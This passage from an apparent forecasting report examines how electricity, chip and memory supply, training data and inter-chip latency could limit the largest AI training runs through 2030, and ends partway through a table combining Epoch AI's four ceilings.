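The IEA and Berkeley forecasts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, the United States would use two thirds of all data center electricity in 2030, and the rest of the world would use only about 300 TWh. The forecasts may differ partly because the Berkeley team chose not to model grid limits, which the IEA expects to slow growth.

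Forecasts that extend AI's recent growth are much higher. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), RAND, a US research organization, projected that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. The IEA's 950 TWh equals an average of 108 GW for all data centers, including those not used for AI. Even if they used half their capacity on average, their total capacity would be about 217 GW, still below RAND's upper figure.

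AI's electricity use is growing faster than the total for data centers. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will triple by 2030, growing about 1.25x a year. If chips also become 1.4x more efficient each year, these data centers' computing power would grow about 1.7x a year. The Berkeley forecast implies faster growth. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15 to 25 percent of data center electricity use. If AI's share was 20 percent in 2024 and AI accounts for all the growth in the Berkeley forecast to 2030, its electricity use would grow 1.5x a year. With the same efficiency gains, its computing power would grow about 2.1x a year.

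Both rates are below the current growth rate of the world's AI compute capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.6x. If either forecast is right, that growth will slow before 2030. The largest training runs could still grow faster than total capacity by taking a larger share of it. In the Berkeley forecast, US data centers would draw 74 GW on average. A 2 × 10^29 FLOP run drawing 6 GW would use about 8 percent of that, so it could be powered if one company secured that much electricity.

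## Chips and memory as a limit

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that data center power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production became the tightest constraint in 2026.

### The production chain

An AI chip goes through four main steps before a developer can use it:

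1. Logic wafers. A factory, or fab, prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer and cuts them apart into dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and one wafer yields about 28 usable H100 dies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.
2. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM. This consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and supplies data to the logic dies very quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.
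3. Advanced packaging. TSMC mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a shared base. Its process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), is the one that nearly every major AI chip uses.
4. Servers. Manufacturers install the finished chips alongside general-purpose processors, ordinary DRAM, storage and networking equipment.

Each chip needs a certain amount of logic, memory and packaging, so output depends on the scarcest of the three:

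chips produced = the smallest of (logic supply ÷ logic per chip), (memory supply ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging supply ÷ packaging per chip)

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. There was enough logic for eight times as many AI chips, but only enough packaging and memory for at most 11 percent more. Doubling TSMC's packaging capacity alone would have allowed only a small increase in chip production before memory ran short.

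Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on production in 2025. The shares alone do not prove this, because HBM and CoWoS have few other uses and AI companies would buy most of the supply even in a glut. But the shares do show that designers could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, while getting more packaging and memory required new capacity. Epoch AI's spending data support the conclusion for memory, which rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent over the same period.

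### Epoch AI's 2024 model

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how many chips a single developer could use for training by 2030. It expected AI chip production to grow 30 to 100 percent a year, matching the recent growth in packaging capacity. Companies' forecasts fell in the lower half of that range. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50 percent a year, which Epoch AI converted to about 35 percent more chips a year after allowing for higher prices. A forecast from AMD implied about 60 percent.

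In the model, one developer had 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips and could use about 80 percent of them for training. In the median case, that came to 100 million H100-equivalents. They would perform 9 × 10^29 FLOP in 4.3 months at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. The 80 percent intervals ran from 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents and from 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

A simplified version of the model shows where the twentyfold range in chips comes from. It starts with 2 million H100s in 2024, the most that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship, and makes each year's chips 1.4x faster than the previous year's.

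| | Production grows 30% a year | Production grows 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2030 | 160 million | 1.5 billion |
| For training, if one developer has 10% | 13 million | 120 million |
| For training, if one developer has 40% | 51 million | 480 million |

(All figures are in H100-equivalents.)

The growth rate changes the result by a factor of nine, and the developer's share by a factor of four. Both would rarely be at their extremes together, so Epoch AI's published range is narrower than the table's 13 to 480 million, even though the full model also included uncertainty about how many wafers TSMC was making. The range in FLOP is fiftyfold because the run could last from two to nine months.

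Chip production has since grown faster than the median forecast required. A developer that has 20 percent of the world's chips and trains on 80 percent of them would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training if the world stock reached 625 million. To reach that from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, the stock would have to double every year through 2030, and it has recently been growing about 2.6x a year.

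The model overestimated how much of the world's computing power one developer could use. OpenAI had about 11 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, near the bottom of the model's range, and about half of its compute that year went to serving users. At those shares, the world's stock of chips would have to grow almost 2.5x a year through 2030 to give one developer 100 million H100-equivalents for training. The median forecast is therefore still possible only if growth hardly slows for another four years.

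Epoch AI also predicted that packaging and memory, not logic wafers, would be the main constraints. That was right for 2025, but logic wafers also became scarce in 2026.

### How the shortage moved

TSMC expanded packaging very quickly. The table's figures through 2025 are midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI used. The 2026 estimate and the 2028 plan come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) describes the 2027 figure as market chatter.

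| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | – |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9x |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more | 1.5x |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3x |

TSMC's packaging capacity grew at a rate near or above the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range through 2026, but its plans for 2027 and 2028 imply average growth of only 1.4x a year. The computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5x a year while packaging has grown about 1.9x, so computing power per packaged wafer has grown about 1.3x a year. If that continues, TSMC's plans would allow total computing power sold to grow about 1.9x a year in 2027 and 2028. Chip designers could exceed this rate by using other packaging companies, such as Amkor and Intel, as some are starting to do.

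Logic became scarce partly because designers moved to a newer manufacturing process. TSMC names its processes in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of the 5 nm process, while its Rubin chips and Google's TPUv7 use 3 nm. The 12 percent share of logic in 2025 was an average across both processes, so it doesn't show how little spare capacity there was at 3 nm. CNAS reports that TSMC used about 70 percent of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year it was using about 100 percent and sometimes more, partly by delaying maintenance. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

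Packaging remained scarce after logic also ran short. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis described packaging as "tight but easing". In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Wei was responding to competition from Intel's packaging and had an interest in stressing demand. But TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), which suggests the shortage was real, since a supplier with spare capacity would struggle to charge that much more. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that all three were in short supply.

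### The memory shortage

Until recently, AI companies could get more memory by buying a larger share of the world's DRAM. According to CNAS, AI now accounts for the majority of DRAM demand, so this source of growth is running out. Memory makers had also cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and improvements in how much data fits on a wafer had stalled. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the smartphone market by 13 percent and the PC market by 11 percent in 2026. Meta decided to keep some older data centers running longer because it could not buy enough new servers.

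Samsung and SK Hynix expect the memory shortage to last for years. In July 2026 Samsung predicted that it would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, called 2027 the likely "worst year" (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October SK Hynix said that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Both companies blamed increasingly complex manufacturing as well as demand (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

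These companies know their own construction plans best, but they benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts at high prices. Outside analysts tend to expect the shortage to end earlier. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, named 2028 as the likely turning point, when a wave of new plants starts production. Hwang's firm, Counterpoint Research, has since moved its forecast forward by more than six months and now expects DRAM capacity to rise 50 percent between 2026 and 2028. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported that investors were already worried about oversupply. Forecasts for 2028 range from a continuing shortage to a glut.

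### Sales by chip maker

Sales kept growing during the shortages, but much faster at some companies than at others. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, grew fastest. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of its TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026 because the number of chips rose 65 percent, to about 800,000, and the company switched to more powerful models. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives the company's revenue. The forecasts of chips shipped in 2026 come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), which separates GPUs from custom chips designed by cloud companies.

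| Seller | Measure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Computing power of TPUs shipped | 2x in one quarter |
| Broadcom | Revenue from AI chips | 3.2x in a year |
| Designers of custom chips | Number of chips, 2026 forecast | 1.45x in a year |
| Nvidia, AMD and other GPU sellers | Number of chips, 2026 forecast | 1.16x in a year |
| All makers | Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x a year |

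The forecasts for 2026 look too low. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that Nvidia had about 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 and that performance per chip has grown about 1.6x a year. Given those figures, the two unit forecasts imply about 2x growth in computing power sold in 2026, less than the 2.5x trend. TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* forecast that Google's TPU shipments would grow by over 40 percent in all of 2026, but Broadcom's shipments grew by more than that in a single quarter.

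Supply limits still affected Google. CNAS reports that a shortage of chip packaging led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million. Broadcom's third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 3.2 million chips a year, so even the fastest-growing supplier was only slightly above the reduced forecast.

### Why chip supply is hard to extrapolate

New fabs typically take two to four years to build, so today's output depends on what a few companies decided several years ago. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI companies rapidly increased their spending on chips, but TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. Forecasters could have foreseen the shortage of 2026 by tracking fab construction, although demand alone would have led them to expect production to accelerate.

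Chip makers had reasons for this caution. Early in the pandemic, car and electronics companies canceled orders, then found when demand recovered that chip factories had given their production slots to other customers. The chip shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Many customers then ordered more than they needed, and manufacturers that expanded to fill those orders were left with too much capacity. By early 2023 there were 31 weeks' worth of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Earlier booms and busts had reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

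Over-ordering during shortages makes orders an unreliable measure of demand. Suppose customers need 150 chips but factories can make only 120. Customers who expect to receive 80 percent of what they order will order 188. The next year they need 180 and factories can make 180, so customers order 180. Orders have fallen by 4 percent although actual need has risen by 20 percent. A manufacturer that based its plans on orders would have built too much in the first year and might cut back in the second.

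There are signs of this behavior now. Counterpoint Research warns of double ordering in servers, and CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes reports of memory hoarding by small traders and major manufacturers. Hoarding can also distort figures for completed sales. The purchases are real, but a forecaster who treats them as a new level of demand will overestimate later sales.

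Memory makers are trying to discourage inflated orders with binding contracts, which require customers to pay for everything they order. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, and Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into such deals. But a customer that signs during a shortage can still commit to buying too much if its revenue falls short of expectations.

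Forecasts are also uncertain because the industry is so concentrated. Nearly every major AI chip depends on TSMC for both logic and packaging, so an investment decision there changes the whole trend. If there were 50 independent suppliers, one company's mistake would hardly affect the total. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real and that a mistake would be a "big disaster" for the company. As a hedge, TSMC keeps some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

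### Whether high prices will bring more supply

Record prices have led companies to produce more where they can expand quickly. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, much less time than a fab takes to build, and packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. High prices also lead companies to shift existing capacity from phones and PCs to AI, but a new fab cannot open sooner than construction allows. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts no relief from SK Hynix's planned factories before late 2027.

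Memory makers could invest more than they do, so construction time only partly explains the limit on memory supply. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of that quarter's profit. According to IDC (2026), the major producers are deliberately showing restraint and putting profitability ahead of volume. Investors may be encouraging this restraint. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow.

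Even a severe memory shortage might delay a very large training run by months rather than many years. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months. If a developer has 10 percent of the world's chips and uses half of them for the run, the world's stock must reach 320 million H100-equivalents. The table starts from about 55 million sold by the end of 2026, including 35 million during that year. Its assumptions are that AI uses half of the world's DRAM in 2026, that total DRAM capacity grows 50 percent every two years, and that memory per H100-equivalent stays the same.

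| AI's share of DRAM in 2028 | Yearly growth in chip sales to 2028 | World stock at the end of 2028 | Stock reaches 320 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory limit | 2.5x | 360 million | Late 2028 |
| 100% | 1.7x | 220 million | Autumn 2029 |
| 70% | 1.45x | 180 million | Spring 2030 |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, since phones, cars and computers will still need memory. It assumes that AI's share keeps rising at the same rate after 2028, in which case the shortage delays the run by about a year and a half. Designers could shorten the delay by using less memory per operation, although they have been putting more HBM in each new generation of chips. The delay would be longer if falling prices led memory makers to cut investment, as they did in 2023.

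## Data and communication speed as limits

Power and chips limit how many operations a developer can perform. The supply of training data limits how many of those operations are worth performing, and the speed of communication between chips limits how many the developer can complete in a training run of a few months.

### Why more compute needs more text

Language models learn from text cut into tokens, short pieces that average about 0.8 English words. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore needs

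C = 6 × N × D

operations. A developer can spend the same compute on a large model with little text or a small model with a lot of it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best results come from increasing both in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that the team trained to test it. Replacing N with D/20 gives

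C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Compute therefore rises with the square of the data. With 30 times more text, the best model is also 30 times larger, and training it takes 900 times more compute. If compute grows 5x a year, data needs to grow only 2.2x a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) found that language models' datasets had grown somewhat faster, at 2.7x a year.

In 2024 Epoch AI used the rule to estimate how large a training run the web could support. The largest known datasets held about 15 trillion tokens. The indexed web, the pages that search engines list, held about 500 trillion once duplicates were removed. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion operations, or nearly 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If the largest run grows 5x a year from GPT-6 Astra, it will reach this level in mid-2029. A run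 of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, more than the whole indexed web.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates the size of the web by assuming that Google's index has about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of text each, and that a token takes up 4 bytes. Its simulation gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. This 16-fold range in tokens corresponds to a 260-fold range in compute.

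Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful, but a model can train on the rest several times. Epoch AI assumed that filtering divides the stock by five and repetition multiplies it by five, so the two adjustments cancel out.

Adding images and video makes the estimate much less certain. Epoch AI put the total for 2030 at 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If the largest run grows 5x a year, it would reach the low end of that compute range in spring 2029 and the high end in 2034. To illustrate the high end, Epoch AI started with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. If this stock doubles by 2030, and developers discard 80 percent of it and train models on the rest ten times, the total is over 20 quadrillion tokens.

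Much of the uncertainty comes from converting images and video into tokens. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, but considered anything from 2 to 290 possible. Its central estimate for all images and video was 400 trillion tokens, while Villalobos and colleagues had estimated 1,650 trillion. There is also little research on whether training on video improves a model's language or reasoning.

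### How the exhaustion date moved

In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would use up all high-quality text in 2024, with 90 percent intervals ending in 2025. In June 2024, the revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the date four years later, to 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032.

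Between the two forecasts, the web hardly changed, but researchers learned that more of it was usable. The first forecast put the stock of high-quality data at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half of it was web pages and half was curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues showed that models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

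Developers have since used more text than the total supply estimated in the first forecast. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion.

The date also depends on what developers want from a model. A smaller model trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends costs more to train to the same ability but less to run for millions of users. If developers use five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the date forecast in 2024 moves up to 2027, and at 100 times it moves up to 2025.

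Published dataset sizes have not kept growing at 2.7x a year. At that rate, the 40 trillion tokens of spring 2025 would have grown to about 130 trillion by June 2026. That month, Microsoft AI (2026) reported training its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens, all from text written by people. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because Microsoft chose not to use AI-generated text, and the developers with the largest training runs do not publish their dataset sizes.

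### What could relieve a shortage

Developers could keep increasing compute after running out of new text by training larger models on the same dataset, although each extra operation would bring less improvement. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this approach could add the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off.

Training on the same data repeatedly helps, but the estimates already include this. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, training on a dataset up to about five times is nearly as good as using new text each time, and further passes have some value up to about 15. The evidence comes from datasets of less than a trillion tokens. One reader of the essay objected that much larger datasets already repeat the same ideas in different words, so repeating them might help less.

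Better selection of training text makes each token more useful. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets and with published methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better datasets reduced the compute needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, for which the Chinchilla rule recommends only about 6 billion tokens. Developers can use only the best text for a run that small, but they have to accept almost all available text when they need 500 trillion tokens.

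**Synthetic data**, which AI models generate, could remove the data limit if it works for all kinds of tasks. It works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. Elsewhere they have to rely on another model's judgment. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can also lose variety and accuracy.

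Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take for a model with N parameters to write the training text for a successor with ten times its training compute. Writing a token normally takes 2N operations, but reasoning step by step to improve quality raises this to 20N. The successor has √10 times as many parameters, so training it on that token takes 6 × √10 × N, or 19N. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it. This would double the compute for a run, which is equivalent to only five months of growth at 5x a year. The calculation is speculative, because it assumes that the extra reasoning makes the text as useful as human writing.

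**Reinforcement learning** needs little human text because the model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI's 2025 report cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its R1 model, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

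*Slowdown After 2028* doubted that such gains could continue. It cited tests in which reinforcement learning improved a model's results when it had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original model did better when both had many. The crossover came somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Reinforcement learning might mostly help a model find answers it could already reach. The faster progress that Epoch AI later measured in reasoning models makes this less likely. But the progress was clearest in mathematics and programming, so reinforcement learning may do less to replace training text in other fields.

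Pretraining has not slowed either, at least at OpenAI. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki, published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A serious shortage of text should have slowed the decline.

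The acceleration may not last. The forum writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The test text also came from OpenAI's own code, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of writing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so it leaves out some of the progress that does not depend on human text.

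### Sparse models need more data

Many recent models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, called the active parameters. This lets developers train a better model with the same compute, but it takes more training tokens per active parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a January 2025 paper that found that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times higher than usual when one parameter in eight is active, and six times higher when one in 32 is. Meta had also found that 40 tokens per parameter, rather than 20, was best for its largest Llama 3 model, which was not sparse. The essay multiplied 40 by three and by six to get ratios of 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

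If r is the number of tokens per active parameter, the compute formula becomes C = 6D²/r. The table shows the results for the 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web. The dates are based on compute growing 5x a year from GPT-6 Astra.

| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Largest run on 500 trillion tokens | Date reached | Tokens needed for 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters active, Chinchilla rule | 20 | 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP | Mid-2029 | 820 trillion |
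| All parameters active, Meta's ratio | 40 | 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP | Start of 2029 | 1,200 trillion |
| One in 8 active | 120 | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | Spring 2028 | 2,000 trillion |
| One in 32 active | 240 | 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Late 2027 | 2,800 trillion |

By this reasoning, a data shortage could be close. GPT-6 Astra's compute would require about 56 trillion training tokens under the Chinchilla rule, but about 190 trillion if only one parameter in 32 is active. Five passes over a dataset of 40 trillion tokens would provide 200 trillion, just enough to cover the larger figure.

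Epoch AI acknowledged in its 2024 report that sparse models could lower its data ceiling at least tenfold, but left them out because researchers poorly understood how much data such models need. The ratios of 120 and 240 are still uncertain because they combine results from two different sets of experiments. A developer can also use less text than the ideal amount and accept a somewhat worse model.

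### Why a training run has a minimum duration

Even with unlimited data, a training run can't be arbitrarily large, because some of its steps have to happen one after another. Training consists of a long series of updates, each with three stages:

1. The chips pass a batch of tokens through the model's layers in order.
2. They work backward through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the errors.
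3. They adjust the parameters.

Each update must wait for the previous one to adjust the parameters, and each layer must wait for the one before it. In very large runs, developers also split the calculations within a layer among many chips, which must exchange results before they can continue. Each exchange involves a delay of a few microseconds, called latency, however little data it carries.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates the resulting limit for a three-month run. Its example model has 120 layers, with four exchanges per layer in each update and 9 microseconds per exchange, so an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. Three months therefore allow about 1.8 billion updates. With 4 million tokens in each batch, as in GPT-3's training, the model can process about 7.3 quadrillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, that corresponds to a run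 of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a limit Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Buying more chips does not raise this limit, because the time is spent waiting for signals.

Larger batches would reduce the number of updates needed, but only up to a point. Each update moves the parameters in a direction averaged over the tokens in the batch. An average over few tokens is unreliable, and adding more improves it. Beyond the critical batch size, the average is already accurate, so larger batches barely reduce the number of updates and waste most of the additional computation.

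### When chips start waiting for data

Chips become less efficient well before a run reaches the latency wall. As more chips share a batch, each gets a smaller piece of the calculation. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but requires moving only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. Halving d therefore reduces the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only a factor of four. If the pieces are small enough, the chip spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them.

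Epoch AI estimates that this begins to cause serious losses in efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run. If training compute grows 5x a year from GPT-6 Astra, the largest run would pass that level in summer 2028. Developers could exceed it at a higher cost. For example, if chips fell from 40 to 20 percent of their peak speed, the same run would need at least twice as many chips. A longer run would ease the problem because it would need fewer chips.

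Faster chips do not necessarily raise the limit on how far training can scale efficiently. Epoch AI found that this limit is lower for the H100 than for its predecessor, the A100, because the H100's arithmetic speed had improved more than its memory and network connections.

Epoch AI's 2024 report on limits to scaling gives a separate range for the latency wall, 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP. It allows runs of up to nine months and starts from batches of 60 million tokens, both of which raise the limit. But it assumes about ten times more delay per layer and more layers in larger models, which lower it. The other estimate, 2 × 10^31 FLOP, lies near the middle of this range. The agreement only mildly supports either figure, because both rely on the same paper by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

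### What would raise the communication limits

Larger batches are the most promising way to raise both limits. Epoch AI assumed that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of model size. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that it grows faster, roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. By their formula, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP under the Chinchilla rule could use batches of about 180 million tokens. At this faster rate, the efficiency losses would begin at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28.

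Models with fewer layers would also need fewer exchanges. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. It is unclear whether developers could leave out those layers from the start.

Engineers could reduce latency directly by connecting chips in a mesh, putting more of them in each server or improving the communication software, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3.1. But progress has been slow. Epoch AI found that latency had improved less since 2017 than any other relevant measure of chip performance.

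Generating synthetic data is easier to spread across many chips than training is, because chips can generate separate pieces of text without constantly exchanging results. If developers used more of their compute for generation, total compute could grow further before communication speed limited it.

### An inventory and a speed limit

Data and latency limit the number of tokens a model can learn from. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens, while latency allows training on about 7.3 quadrillion in three months. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a model would use up the web's text at about one two-hundredth of the compute that latency allows. Synthetic data could remove the data limit but not the latency limit, because the model would still have to process the generated tokens in sequential updates.

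The amount of text available for training depends on what researchers consider useful. Their estimate of usable text rose 30-fold between 2022 and 2024, although the web barely changed. A forecast of when the text will run out therefore depends partly on what researchers will learn about filtering, repetition and synthetic data. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for the data ceiling are about five years apart if compute grows 5x a year.

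Its range for the latency wall covers only about two years, because engineers can measure most of the inputs. The wall can still move, because most of the 9-microsecond delay between nearby chips comes from hardware and software. Light crosses a meter of optical fiber in about 5 nanoseconds. But moving the wall takes better networks or training methods, whereas a new way of counting data can raise the data limit immediately.

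The latency wall is about 100 times higher than the compute needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so it would not limit such a run. A shortage of text or slow data movement could make the run less efficient, but neither would make it impossible.

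## From uncertain limits to a spread of dates

Power, chips, data and communication speed each limit the size of the largest training run, and the published ranges for these limits span a factor of 30 or more. To turn the ranges into dates, a forecaster has to combine the limits, work out when compute will reach the lowest one, and decide how fast compute will grow after that.

### The lowest ceiling decides

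A training run needs all its inputs at once, so it can be no larger than the lowest ceiling allows:

largest run = the smallest of (power ceiling, chip ceiling, data ceiling, latency ceiling)

The smallest of several uncertain quantities is usually lower than the median of any one of them. Suppose three limits on the size of a training run each have a median of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so each has an even chance of allowing a run of that size. If the limits are independent, the chance that all three allow it is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight.

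The combined median is the level that all three ceilings have an even chance of exceeding. Each ceiling must therefore have a 0.79 probability of exceeding it, the cube root of one half, so the combined median lies at about the 21st percentile of each ceiling. If each has an 80 percent interval from 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, the combined median is about 4.6 × 10^28 FLOP. Compute growing 4x a year would reach that level about a year before it reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the midpoint of the interval on a log scale.

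The same effect can make a set of reassuring findings misleading. If three separate studies each find an 80 percent chance that their input is sufficient, the chance that all three inputs are sufficient may be only 51 percent.

Correlation between the ceilings weakens the effect. If the logarithms of three ceilings follow normal distributions and each pair has correlation ρ, the chance that all three exceed their medians is

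1/8 + 3 × arcsin(ρ) / 4π

This gives one in eight when the correlation ρ is 0, one in four when it is 0.5, and one in two when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined median in the example rises from 4.6 × 10^28 to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

Real ceilings are probably correlated, because an AI boom brings investment to power plants and chip factories at the same time. Some ceilings also depend on the same inputs. A longer run raises both the power and chip ceilings, and so does giving one developer a larger share of the industry's resources.

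### How Epoch AI combined four ceilings

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI used the minimum rule to judge whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. For each uncertain input, such as the growth of chip production, the researchers chose a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile and fitted a probability distribution to them. They then drew values at random from these distributions and calculated the four ceilings.

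Some inputs tended to be high or low together. For example, growth in US data center power and growth in chip production had a correlation of 0.5. The estimated stocks of text, images and video had correlations of 0.7 with each other.

To calculate the power ceiling, the model first took the lower of two limits on a network of data centers, one set by electricity and the other by the links between sites, because a network needs both. It then took the higher of that result and the limit for a single large campus, because a developer could train on either.

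One of the correlations looks mistaken. The researchers reasoned that developers short of power or chips would train for longer, so slow growth in supply should go with long runs. But their table shows a correlation of +0.5 between run length and the growth of both power and chip production, which pairs slow growth with short runs. If the simulation used the same sign, it exaggerated both the bad and the good cases, so its ranges for power and chips are probably too wide.

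The table lists the four ceilings for 2030. The last column is a rough calculation that treats each range as an 80 percent interval on a logarithmic scale.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 | Chance of allowing 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, for a network of US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 50% |
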